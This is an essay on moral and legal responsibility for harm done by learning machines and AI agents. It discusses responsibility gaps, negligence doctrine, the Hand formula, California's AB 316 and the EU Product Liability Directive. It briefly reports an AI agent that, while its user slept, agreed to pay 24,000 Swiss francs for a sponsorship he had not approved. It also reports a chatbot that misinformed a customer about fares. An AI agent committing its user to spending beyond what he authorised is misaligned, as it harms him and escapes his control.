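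He starts with the example of a family. If a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap at dinner, we expect the parents to apologise and help clean up, even if they did nothing wrong. Parents who only told the child off, as a stranger at the next table might, would seem to misunderstand what being a parent involves. Similarly, a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own will feel a kind of regret that a bystander does not. The philosopher Bernard Williams, who described this case, thought the driver keeps a special connection to the death even though he was not at fault.

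Goetze calls this connection moral entanglement. It arises when we cannot clearly separate one person's agency from the behaviour of someone or something else. Designers are entangled with a learning system because they choose its training data, set the goal it learns to pursue and decide when it has trained enough. If the system does harm, they should apologise, explain what happened, compensate the victims where possible and correct the system. They may also take some of the credit for any good it does, as parents may for an admirable child.

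This account fits many people's reactions to accidents, and it gives victims more than an announcement that nobody was at fault. But Goetze makes the duty's strength depend on how central the connection is to a person's identity. A programmer who cares little about the job might then owe victims less than a devoted colleague who did the same work, which seems wrong. The account also deals mainly with what designers owe after something goes wrong, and less with how much they should have done to prevent it.

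### Tracing responsibility back to the decision to delegate

Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, looks for responsibility at an earlier point. In one of her cases, a care home uses robots that help residents stand up and adapt to each resident. The developers worked with gerontologists and physical therapists. A resident called Tom expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside. The robot pulls too hard, for no discernible reason, and wrenches his shoulders and wrists.

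Porter grants Matthias that nobody may have had enough control or knowledge at the moment of the injury. But she argues that harm can still be attributed to people who took part in the decision to delegate the task. The designers and those who approved the robot decided that it was fit to lift people, and someone at the home decided to use it on Tom. We can attribute the injury to all of them, meaning it is a proper basis for judging them morally.

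Developers are also blameworthy if they were negligent, if they considered only the probability and severity of harm and left moral values out of the assessment, or if the robot's purpose did not justify exposing people to the risk. The developers of Tom's robot might not be blameworthy, since it relieved staff of exhausting work and they had consulted the right experts. A company might be blameworthy if it released an equally well-tested robot as a publicity stunt.

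Porter's account explains why designers cannot excuse themselves just by pointing out that the machine acted alone. It also requires more of them than hazard analysis usually does, because they must decide whether a risk is worth imposing as well as how large it is. A defender of Matthias could object that being open to moral judgement is much less than being to blame. If everyone is judged to have acted well, nobody is to blame for Tom's injury, and a gap in blame remains.

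### When does a gap occur?

Königs asks those who believe in responsibility gaps to say when they occur. He defines such a gap as a case where a system's autonomy is the reason nobody can justly be blamed for what it did. He then describes an engineer who sends out a vehicle that she cannot control or predict with any precision. She makes no effort to anticipate or reduce the risks, and the vehicle injures bystanders. She is plainly to blame, since the vehicle's autonomy does not excuse her carelessness.

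So a gap can occur only where people took due care and meant no harm. Königs asks what conduct would be blameless if it led an autonomous system to cause harm, but blameworthy if it led a conventional machine to cause the same harm. One candidate is knowingly allowing errors. A thermostat maker would be careless to sell a device that tried random temperatures, whereas a lift that learns has to experiment to some extent. But the lift maker still has to confine the experiments to fairly harmless choices and show that the benefits justify them. The thermostat maker fails the same test because its experiments serve no purpose, so autonomy itself does not seem to excuse the lift maker.

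Königs also thinks that any remaining gaps would do little harm. Careless designers could still be blamed, so gaps would not encourage the carelessness that some people worry about. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (2025), replies that a gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers no one. This is partly a dispute about words. If "gap" means a lack of responsibility that ought to worry us, Königs can accept that some accidents are nobody's fault and deny that they are gaps.

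Accidents of that sort are familiar. According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and that we accept this. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps in blame are acceptable, but reply that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, while people still disagree about what it means for AI. Until they settle this, it may be unclear whether a designer was careless or unlucky.

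### Recent work and AI agents

Much philosophical work from 2025 tries to explain away the responsibility gap or break it into smaller problems. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) denies that using autonomous AI causes such a gap. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the problem reduces either to the old problem of many hands or to the question of whether groups can be responsible as groups.

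Gong (2025) proposes that when nobody seems responsible for a harm, responsibility should go primarily to people who voluntarily did something that put the situation beyond control and who expected to benefit personally from it. The maker of the learning lifts meets both conditions. The proposal works less well for a volunteer who releases an agent for free and expects nothing in return, although the victims may be just as badly hurt. It also needs an argument that expecting a benefit makes people deserve blame, rather than just making it fair that they pay.

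AI agents are a harder case for these proposals because so many people influence what they do. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that users, developers, deployers and third parties all lack complete control over an agent, which makes it hard to blame any one of them, and warns that an agent might commit a crime for which no one is responsible. An agent's behaviour may depend on a developer's standing instructions, a user's request, text the model itself produced and the actions of other agents. But under the second of the five rules, a person's responsibility does not shrink simply because others share it. The difficulty is often one of evidence, since investigators may be unable to tell whose part went wrong.

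The evidence may be even worse if the agent has no identifiable owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises this case and recommends finding ways to hold either the agent or someone associated with it accountable. Sparrow's objection that machines cannot suffer would not rule out holding the agent accountable if that meant only shutting it down or seizing money it controlled. Even so, somebody built the agent and released it. Designers can foresee that some owners will disappear, and can build agents that others can trace and stop.

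All these replies leave only a narrow gap in responsibility. Suppose the company with the pavement robots studied the streets, limited the robots' speed, told the supermarket what the tests had shown and had good reason to release the robots. A robot then injures a cyclist in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed. Nobody deserves blame for that injury, though the company still owes the cyclist an explanation and must look for a way to prevent another. The company can use this excuse only if it shows what it did to anticipate harm.

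## The view that designers are at fault only for harm they could have foreseen

On this view, designers are at fault for a harm if they left out a precaution that a reasonable designer would have taken after foreseeing harm of that kind. Designers who took every precaution a reasonable designer would have taken are not at fault, however bad the accident. The view keeps Matthias's idea that blame requires some foresight, but it requires only that designers could have foreseen the kind of harm, which designers of learning machines often can. Most of its detail comes from negligence law, because judges have had to decide what counts as foreseeable in many real accidents.

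### Releasing a machine known to be unpredictable

Someone who lets off a rocket in a crowded street cannot excuse himself by saying that nobody could have known which way it would fly, because he knew its path was unpredictable and that was a good reason not to light it. A company that releases a learning machine is in a similar position. It can limit what the machine is able to do, test it for longer, release only a few at first or keep it off the market. Doing none of these things can be careless, even if nobody could have predicted the particular act that hurt someone.

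In *An Education Theory of Fault for Autonomous Systems* (2021), the roboticists Smart and Grimm and the law professor Hartzog look for fault in this earlier conduct. They concede that developers cannot make a complex robot fully predictable outside highly controlled settings. But developers control how much they test it and how clearly they explain its limits. A robot may fail because its sensors don't recognise an object, as when a car mistakes a lorry for a cloud, or because its software doesn't capture what people meant by the goal they set. The tests may also leave out a situation they should have covered, or the developer may know of a limit and not tell the buyer.

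Smart and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea. In 2015 it sucked in the hair of a woman who was asleep on the floor, and paramedics had to free her. Smart and colleagues suggest that the designers may never have thought of people sleeping on floor mats, which is more common in Asia than in Europe or the Americas. The designers could not have predicted the robot's path that day, but they didn't need to in order to foresee the risk. They could have asked what people in South Korea do on their floors.

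Smart and colleagues also prefer specific warnings to broad disclaimers. An owner can act on "do not run it while someone is asleep on the floor" but not on "this robot may behave unpredictably." But a warning mainly protects people who read it. Pedestrians whom a delivery robot might hit have never seen its manual, so its designer has to rely more on testing and on the design itself.

### The kind of harm and the way it happens

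In common-law countries such as England, Australia and the United States, judges have built up much of the law of negligence case by case. A leading case on foresight is *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Morts Dock & Engineering Company Ltd* (1961), usually called *The Wagon Mound* after the ship involved. The Privy Council in London heard it on appeal from New South Wales. A shipping company's employees had carelessly spilled furnace oil into a bay. The oil spread to a dock, fouled the slipways and later caught fire, causing far more damage.

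The trial judge found that the company could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn when spread on water. The dock's owners had themselves insisted that the spill must have been petrol, because it had caught fire. Under a rule from 1921, the company still had to pay, since the fire was a "direct" result of its carelessness. The Privy Council rejected that rule and held that a careless person is liable only for kinds of damage that a reasonable person would have foreseen.

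One of the Privy Council's arguments concerns two neighbours. Suppose a careless act causes both of them the same unforeseeable damage, and also causes one of them some trivial, foreseeable damage. Under the old rule, only that neighbour could claim for the unforeseeable damage, although the trivial damage has nothing to do with it. The Privy Council also thought it too harsh to make people pay for grave and unforeseeable consequences of a slight mistake. It added that judges must ask what a reasonable person would have foreseen beforehand, because "after the event even a fool is wise".

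Two years later, in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords made clear that the way the harm happens need not be foreseeable. One evening in November 1958, Post Office workmen in Edinburgh went for a tea break and left an open manhole unattended, with a tent over it and lighted paraffin lamps around it. Two boys, aged eight and ten, took a lamp into the tent, and the younger boy knocked it into the hole. Paraffin vapour from the lamp exploded, and the boy fell in and suffered severe burns.

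Experts agreed that nobody would have expected the explosion. The Scottish courts therefore rejected the boy's claim, and one of their judges reasoned that an explosion differed in kind from the accidents the workmen should have foreseen. The House of Lords disagreed, because the workmen should have foreseen that a child might burn himself with a lamp, and an explosion was only one way for that to happen. Lord Reid described the lamp as "a known source of danger" that had "behaved in an unpredictable way", and held that this was no defence. It also did not matter that the burns were worse than anyone would have expected.

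Lord Reid's description could fit many learning machines. If a delivery robot hits a pedestrian after a sequence of turns that no engineer would have predicted, the company cannot use their unpredictability as a defence, because it should have foreseen that a robot might hit someone. The poisonous wheel dust is more like the burning oil in *The Wagon Mound*, because no toxicologist had reason to suspect it.

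Lord Reid also allowed that a new and unexpected factor might be the real cause of an accident. He discussed an earlier case in which visitors carrying an urn of hot tea spilled it on some children. If the ceiling had fallen and upset the urn, he said, the owners of the building would not have been liable merely for failing to move the children away. Likewise, a company that neglected its robot's brakes would not be liable for that neglect if a lorry mounted the pavement and knocked the robot into a crowd.

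### How broadly to describe the harm

The rule requires courts to decide what counts as one "kind" of harm, and their choice can settle a case. In *Jolley v Sutton*, a council had left a rotten boat on its land. Boys jacked it up to repair it, and it injured one of them when the jack went through the wood. The trial judge asked whether children might meddle with the boat and hurt themselves, and found for the injured boy. In the Court of Appeal's decision, *Regina v London Borough of Sutton, ex parte Jolley*, Lord Woolf asked instead whether anyone could have foreseen an accident to boys working under a propped-up boat. He thought not, and the boy lost. In 2000 the House of Lords returned to the broader description, and the boy won.

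When a machine learns new behaviour, lawyers have even more room to argue about how to describe the harm it causes. Suppose a delivery robot learns that people step aside sooner if it drives close behind them, and it startles an old man, who steps off the kerb in front of a cyclist. The company could accurately describe the harm as "a robot teaches itself to herd pedestrians into traffic" and say that nobody foresaw it. The old man's lawyer could also accurately describe it as "a moving robot causes an injury to someone near it" and argue that it was foreseeable.

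After *Hughes*, the lawyer's description seems to fit this case better. Lord Pearce warned in *Hughes* that demanding too much precision would be unfair, "since the facets of misadventure are innumerable". His warning applies especially to a learning machine, because anything it learns will be something nobody expected if it is described in enough detail.

But a description of the harm can also be too broad. The legal scholar Anat Lior has argued that alignment failures, in which an AI system does something its designers or users did not want, are foreseeable as a class even when the individual failures are not. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, accepts that this helps to show that somebody owed a duty of care, but adds that it does not show how a court should divide the fault between a user and a developer. The test also excludes almost nothing if "the system does something unwanted" counts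 as a kind of harm, because almost every injury caused by an AI system is then foreseeable.

One way to choose a description is to ask what dangers the precaution that the designer left out would have guarded against. Lord Pearce did something like this in *Hughes* when he asked whether the accident was "within the risk created by the negligence". If the company should have made its robots keep a metre away from people, that is partly because a robot that comes too close may hit or startle them. The old man's injury falls within that risk. If the robot's battery had leaked and poisoned a dog, the failure to keep robots a metre from people would have been irrelevant, and the dog's owner would have had to show some other failure.

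The same approach works for software agents. Yao discusses a case that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a sponsorship. Nobody would have predicted that particular deal, but a designer who lets an agent negotiate by message can foresee that it may promise money its user never meant to spend, and a spending limit would have guarded against that.

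### The Hand formula

This view doesn't require designers to take every precaution against every foreseeable harm. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand set out a now-common way to decide which precautions are reasonable.

The case concerned the *Anna C*, a barge in New York harbour. In January 1944, men from a tug adjusted the ropes of a row of barges, which then broke loose. A tanker's propeller made a hole in the *Anna C*, which sank with a cargo of flour. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking, because the man who was supposed to look after it had been away for 21 hours. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless too.

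Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is careless if:

B < P × L

He put no numbers into the formula. He noted that the danger grows when a storm threatens or the harbour is crowded, but added that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". He held that the owner should have had someone aboard during the working hours of daylight, because the harbour was busy and the days were short. The owner therefore had to bear part of the loss from the sinking.

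The delivery robots can supply some numbers. The fleet makes 50,000 trips a day and has about 182.5 collisions a year. If the average collision does 5,000 euros' worth of harm, the yearly harm is:

182.5 × 5,000 = 912,500 euros

Suppose a speed limiter for the whole fleet would cost 200,000 euros a year and prevent 40 per cent of the collisions. As it would not prevent all of them, we compare its cost only with the harm it would prevent:

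0.4 × 912,500 = 365,000 euros

The burden is smaller than the harm prevented, so leaving out the limiter is careless.

Whether a precaution is worth taking can depend on which others are in place. Suppose an extra sensor costs 150,000 euros a year and prevents a fifth of the remaining collisions. Without the limiter, it would prevent 182,500 euros' worth of harm, so it would be worth fitting. With the limiter, the remaining harm is 547,500 euros. The sensor would prevent only 109,500 euros of that, so a company that had fitted the limiter could reasonably leave the sensor out.

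When a precaution takes almost no effort or money, even a small probability of harm is enough to put someone at fault for not taking it. In *Jolley v Sutton London Borough Council*, the House of Lords held the council liable for a foreseeable but not particularly likely injury caused by a boat it had failed to remove. Preventing the injury would have required nothing extra of the council, which ought to have removed the boat anyway. Similarly, a designer who could block a dangerous command with one line of code would have little excuse for leaving it available, even if an agent would rarely use it.

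An obvious moral weakness of the formula is that it weighs the company's costs against other people's injuries as if the same party bore both, although the company keeps the money it saves and pedestrians get hurt. The harms averaged to get 5,000 euros may also include an occasional death. Porter's complaint about risk assessments that consider only probability and severity applies here too. A defender could answer that L should include everything that matters about an injury, and that people accept similar trade-offs whenever they build roads. That is a fair answer, but it leaves whoever chooses the value of L to settle most of the moral question.

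### When nobody knows the probability

The calculation above relied on a collision rate that the company could learn from millions of trips. Before release, the company might have only a test of, say, 10,000 trips without a collision. The table shows three collision rates the robots might turn out to have.

| Collision rate | Yearly harm (euros) | Harm the limiter would prevent (euros) | Chance of a clean test |
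|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 trips | 9,125,000 | 3,650,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 trips | 912,500 | 365,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 trips | 91,250 | 36,500 | 99% |

The limiter pays for itself if it prevents 200,000 euros' worth of harm, which happens at 100 collisions a year, or one per 182,500 trips. Leaving it out would therefore be careless at the first two rates but not at the third. The clean test barely helps distinguish the second rate from the third, and it doesn't even rule out the first.

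This does not let the company treat P as zero. If it considers the three rates equally likely, it should expect the limiter to prevent about 1,350,000 euros' worth of harm a year, nearly seven times the cost. Uncertainty about the rate is then a reason to include the limiter, because leaving it out would lose far more at the highest rate than it would save at the lowest. But the result depends on the probabilities the company gives the rates. If other evidence, perhaps from a similar robot, makes the lowest rate 99 per cent likely and the highest only one per cent, the expected saving falls to about 73,000 euros, less than the limiter costs, and the company may leave it out.

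For a new kind of machine, the two sides may disagree less about the formula than about these weights, which no court can look up. The weights are even harder to estimate for a robot that keeps learning, because its collision rate may change after release. The company can at least count collisions from the first day and fit the limiter if there are too many. It may also have been careless not to test more, since the cost of testing is one of the burdens a reasonable designer has to consider.

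### Defective designs

In the United States, people injured by a product can also sue on the ground that its design was defective. Many courts apply a risk-utility test, which weighs a design's dangers against its benefits. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and law professors, gave an influential version of the test in its 1998 restatement of product liability law. Under this version, roughly, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it.

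A court applying this risk-utility test would compare the company's robot with the same robot plus a speed limiter. It would consider how many injuries the limiter would prevent, how much it would cost and whether slower robots could still deliver groceries usefully. The arithmetic is much like Hand's. The main difference from negligence is that the court evaluates the robot rather than the company's conduct, so an injured person may not have to prove who in the company decided to leave out the limiter, or why.

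Whether a design is defective depends on how it compares with another design, not with a human doing the same job. A delivery robot that hurts fewer people than bicycle couriers do can still be defective if a cheap limiter would have made it safer.

The test is harder to apply to a flaw inside a trained network. An injured person cannot point to a faulty line of code among the network's billions of numbers, and a network trained differently might have had other faults. It is usually easier to point to a safeguard the designer could have put around the network, such as a speed limit or a step that asks the user before spending money. In California, since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once an injured person shows that a design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

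### California's AB 316

Since 1 January 2026, designers sued in California have not been able to avoid these questions by arguing that the machine, not the company, caused the harm. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence from asserting that it "autonomously caused the harm". The law covers any engineered or machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence its surroundings, so it applies to much more than the latest AI agents.

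The law still allows other defences, so a defendant may present evidence about causation, foreseeability or whether somebody else was partly at fault. The company with the robots could therefore argue that no reasonable designer would have suspected the wheel dust, but not that it is blameless because the robot chose its own route.

The legislators acted mainly as a precaution. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), there were no examples of anyone using the defence successfully. The committee cited a failed attempt in Canada. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could book a full-fare flight to his grandmother's funeral and apply for the bereavement fare afterwards. The airline refused him the discount and argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal ordered the airline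 to pay him $812.02. The committee reasoned that companies will spend more on safety if they expect to be liable for careless design, testing or deployment, and it did not want them to escape that liability by blaming a system's autonomy.

The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that courts might read the bill as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved, even evidence relevant to foreseeability. The committee replied that defendants could still rebut each part of the claim against them. The version it considered in June 2025 did not state this explicitly, but the enacted law does.

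TechNet also told the Assembly that the bill risked creating strict liability. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection answered in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) that the bill "does not alter the basis for liability". That seems right, so the law falls short of the committee's slogan, "humans are on the hook for harms they cause". If a California company takes reasonable care and its robot injures someone anyway, the injured person still cannot win a negligence claim.

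The boundary between the barred argument and the permitted ones is less clear. According to an earlier analysis quoted by the Assembly committee, defendants might argue that an AI system "acted unforeseeably", and the bill sought to bar this argument. Yet the enacted text still allows evidence about foreseeability. Suppose the developer of Heyneman's agent told a court that the agent had independently done something nobody could have foreseen. On the most natural reading, the developer may try to show that a reasonable developer would not have expected an unauthorised deal, but adding that the agent acted independently would not help the defence.

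In *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense*, the law firm Baker Botts notes that the ban covers everyone from the developer of the underlying model to the business that deploys the finished system, even if that business could see little of how the model worked. The firm advises companies to keep records of testing, monitoring and human oversight, which they may need to show that they took reasonable care.

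Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act, which took effect on the same day, concentrates instead on intentional misconduct, according to Baker Botts. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against granting legal personhood to AI (Mukherjee and Chang, *Operational Agency*, 2026). Those laws would block a claim like Air Canada's that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, but they don't define how careful a designer must be.

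### Proposed standards of care for developers

AB 316 doesn't say that either. Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard, which despite its name applies to developers. It draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on how people plan together. Two people who share a plan keep each other informed and check before doing something the other has not agreed to. An AI agent can seem to share a plan with its user without doing either, so Yao wants developers to build these habits into it through four kinds of safeguard:

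- The agent describes any high-risk act, such as a large payment or an irreversible change, and gets the user's confirmation first.
- When it gives advice that someone may rely on, it shows its sources and how uncertain it is.
- During long tasks and in sensitive areas, it checks that it is still pursuing what the user wanted.
- The developer or deployer keeps records of instructions, actions and approvals that nobody can secretly alter.

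Under this standard, the designer of Heyneman's agent would have been careless if the agent could accept the sponsorship without asking Heyneman. A court could establish this from the code, the interface and the records, without explaining why the network produced the messages it did. Yao also suggests that courts should be able to hold missing records against the company that controlled them. This matters because the company most likely to be sued usually holds the best evidence.

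A checklist is easier to apply than a general duty of care, but designers may be able to satisfy it with safeguards that do little. An agent that asks for approval two hundred times a day has a confirmation step, but its user will probably soon approve everything without reading it. Yao recognises that users may become used to such requests and that the standard still needs testing. A court would have to ask whether the step was likely to work, which brings back some of the judgement that the checklist was meant to replace.

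Mukherjee and Chang's *Operational Agency* offers courts a way to gather evidence rather than a list of required features. It proposes using an AI system's safety architecture to stand in for the care of the people behind it, its pursuit of goals for intent, and its predictions for foresight. The safety architecture fits the fault view best, because people decide which safeguards to build. Predictions are weaker evidence, since a robot might calculate that a pedestrian was about to step out even if its designers had never considered such a case. But a court can infer carelessness from the safety architecture only if it knows what a careful designer would have built.

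In an older trade, a court could look at what other firms do. If every other builder fits a handrail, a builder who leaves one out will have trouble justifying the omission. Designers of AI agents have few settled customs. Yao finds parts of the proposed standard in existing products, but "only in technical form". Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, may ask for approval before it edits a file or runs a command. Yao is concerned with whether agents also stop before they commit a user to a contract or publish a damaging claim about someone. Critics of the fault view can object that, without a custom, a jury may invent the standard after the accident.

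In the barge case, Hand thought that custom might settle whether someone had to stay aboard at night, but he did not treat it as decisive in general. He cited an 1843 judgment against the owners of an unattended schooner that broke loose in Provincetown Harbor, even though leaving ships unattended was the custom there. Courts can therefore find a designer careless for omitting a precaution that was plainly worth taking, even if no competitor took it. This test works well for a spending limit that takes an afternoon to write, but less well for an expensive safeguard with uncertain benefits, which a careful designer could reasonably have included or left out.

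Legislators could settle more of this in advance. SB 813, a bill before a California Senate committee in June 2025, proposed that courts presume a developer not liable if an approved private body had certified its system, unless the injured person showed otherwise. Another California law, SB 53, already requires developers of the most advanced models to have safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Such documents may gradually create the missing custom. But if courts judged companies only against their own frameworks, a company could lower its legal duty by promising less.

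Some writers doubt that courts can determine fault when AI agents cause harm. In *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026), Mukherjee and Chang argue that what the human did and what the machine did can become impossible to separate. For such harms, they would replace the search for a cause with strict liability or no-fault compensation. Yao would also apply strict liability where an agent abandons its user's goal for another. Defenders of the fault view can reply that a court does not have to reconstruct every step if it can establish that a reasonable safeguard was missing and would have prevented the harm. Under the fault view, however, someone injured by a machine that had every reasonable safeguard would still receive no compensation from its designer.

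## The view that designers should pay even for harm they could not foresee

Even with the speed limiter, the delivery robots cause about 547,500 euros of harm a year. Under strict liability, the company would pay for it. Supporters of strict liability treat compensation for injuries as a cost of running the robots, along with electricity.

### Why a careful designer might still have to pay

Justice Roger Traynor made an early case for this view in *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), after a bottle exploded in the hand of a California waitress. The rest of the court decided for her on ordinary negligence grounds, but Traynor would have made the bottler pay whether or not it had been careless. He argued that an injury can ruin the person who suffers it, while the maker can insure against it and spread the cost over everything it sells. The waitress was also in no position to find out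 what had happened at the plant.

Someone injured by a learning robot usually has a harder time proving carelessness than the waitress did, because the cause may lie inside a trained network and the company holds the logs. A rule that requires such proof may therefore leave people without compensation even when the company was careless.

Another argument is that it is fairer for the company to pay, because it earns money on every trip, while a pedestrian hit by a robot gets nothing from the trip. Shoppers also benefit, through cheaper deliveries, and the company can pass the cost on to them. Spread over 18.25 million trips a year, 547,500 euros comes to three cents a trip.

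In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Steven Shavell also pointed out that in negligence cases, courts judge how carefully people act but rarely how often. A careful driver is not negligent for taking a pointless trip. So a company that takes reasonable care can ignore the remaining harm when it decides how many robots to send out.

Suppose one delivery in twenty takes place after dark on unlit streets, and these trips cause half of the remaining harm:

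273,750 euros ÷ 912,500 trips = 0.30 euros a trip

If the company earns 20 cents on each night trip, and the customers would be almost as happy with a delivery the next morning, the night trips do more harm than good. The company keeps running them under a fault rule, because it earns 182,500 euros a year from them, but stops under strict liability, because it would lose ten cents a trip. A court could in principle use Hand's formula to find the night trips careless, but it would have to know what each trip was worth.

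The argument works best when the party that pays also decides how many trips to run, but here the supermarket decides. If the designer sells its robots at a flat price, the supermarket has no reason to cancel the night deliveries, however much the designer has to pay for harm. A fee for each trip, higher after dark, would solve this.

A harder objection is that charging only the robots can shift deliveries to a more dangerous method. If bicycle couriers cause five cents' worth of harm per trip, and careful couriers pay for none of it, a three-cent charge on robots alone makes the safer method more expensive. Some deliveries will go back to the couriers, and more people will get hurt. The obvious answer is to charge the couriers as well, but a special rule for autonomous systems does not cover them.

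### The European Union's new directive

The European Union has had liability without fault for defective products since 1985. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the old rules for products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Member states must write its articles into national law. The recitals, explanatory paragraphs before the articles, help courts interpret them. In the text from shortly before publication, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), recital 2 calls liability without fault "the sole means of adequately addressing" the fair division of technological risk.

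Software now counts as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the company that provides an AI system counts as its manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if people develop or supply it noncommercially. But a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after they released the product. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software under their control, including software that lacks a necessary safety update. A manufacturer that can send updates counts as having control. The company with the delivery robots therefore could not escape liability for a robot's dangerous behaviour by showing that the robot had learned it after release.

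Under Article 7(2)(c), courts must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. Under recital 32, a manufacturer whose product has the "ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm. Under recital 31, the manufacturer cannot make an otherwise defective product non-defective by adding a long list of warnings.

However, the product must still be defective, meaning that it lacks the safety that the law requires or that the public is entitled to expect, so the Directive is much narrower than the rule for blasting with dynamite. If a robot with good brakes and a speed limiter hits someone who steps out from behind a van, a court may well find no defect, and the injured person gets nothing. Victims could therefore bear much of the 547,500 euros themselves. Courts will also have to decide what safety the public may expect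 of a machine that does a human job, and the Directive sets no fixed comparison.

### Proving a defect nobody can see

Injured people still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but Articles 9 and 10 make this easier. One example is the old man who stepped off the kerb because a robot had learned to drive close behind people. Once he has made his claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and the robot's logs. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective. The court also presumes this if he shows that the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that sort of injury, or that it obviously malfunctioned. The lawmakers give an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction.

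It may be impossible to explain the injury from the logs, because the habit is buried in a trained network. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the man need only show that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of his injury. The European Parliament and Council explain in recital 48 that he does not have to describe how the AI system works, or even why its workings make his case hard to prove. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

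This addresses much of the complaint about proof without making companies pay for every accident. It may also help people with weak claims, since "likely" is a modest standard and a company may be no better able than the victim to explain its own network.

### Unexpected behaviour and undiscoverable defects

Recital 32 is hard to reconcile with the development risk defence in Article 11(1)(e). Under that defence, a manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, so a company cannot rely on its own ignorance. But if nobody could have discovered a behaviour before the machine learned it, the defence appears to excuse a manufacturer who would be liable under recital 32.

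As with kinds of harm in negligence, the outcome depends on how the defect is described. The company could say the defect was the robot's habit of following people closely, which no test could have found at release because the habit did not yet exist. The old man's lawyer could say the defect was a design that let the robot acquire dangerous habits and had no fixed rule about distance. The company knew about that because it had designed the robot that way.

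Two decisions under the 1985 rules favour the lawyer. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients in England had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the infection, but for part of the period they had no test to identify the infected bags. The High Court rejected the development risk defence because the risk was already known. In 2009, Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered side airbags that had gone off without a crash. It held that the defence depended on whether anyone could have recognised the general danger of the chosen design, rather than the particular fault. On this approach, a manufacturer cannot use the defence if that kind of harm was foreseeable.

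But knowing only that a learning machine may do something unexpected cannot be enough to defeat the defence. Otherwise no maker of such a machine could ever use it, and Article 11 makes no exception for learning machines. Article 18 lets member states keep existing laws that exclude the defence, but any new exclusion must be limited to specific categories of product and justified by the public interest. It would be odd if a recital, which cannot override an article, had already abolished the defence for learning machines throughout the EU.

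The two provisions fit together best if recital 32 stops a manufacturer from blaming the machine's learning, while the defence still covers kinds of danger that nobody could have suspected. The company would then pay for the old man's injury but not for illnesses caused by the poisonous wheel dust. No court has yet ruled on this reading.

The company could later become liable even for the dust. Recital 52 refers to knowledge throughout the time a product is under the manufacturer's control. If toxicologists discover the poison while the company is still updating the robots, the company would struggle to use the defence against people who breathe in the dust afterwards. It could reply that ignorance at release is enough, because Article 11 refers to knowledge at release "or" during the period of control. The first victims may also have time to sue, because the usual ten-year limit rises to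 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

Where they live may matter more. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will continue to exclude the defence altogether. Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products, and Hungary limits it for medicines. The same dust could therefore lead to compensation in Finland but not in Germany.

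### Losses and places the Directive does not reach

The Directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data. If an AI agent deletes someone's family photographs, for example, its designer could have to pay to recover them. The Directive does not cover purely financial loss, invasion of privacy, discrimination or damage to property used only for work.

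These rules leave out much of the harm that software agents are likely to cause. Sebastian Heyneman, whose agent promised 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship, would have no claim under them, because he suffered no injury and lost no property or data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) says that businesses selling agents under their own brand are likewise liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money. JPMorgan, for one, leaves the losses from an AI agent with the customer. People can still sue under contract law or for negligence.

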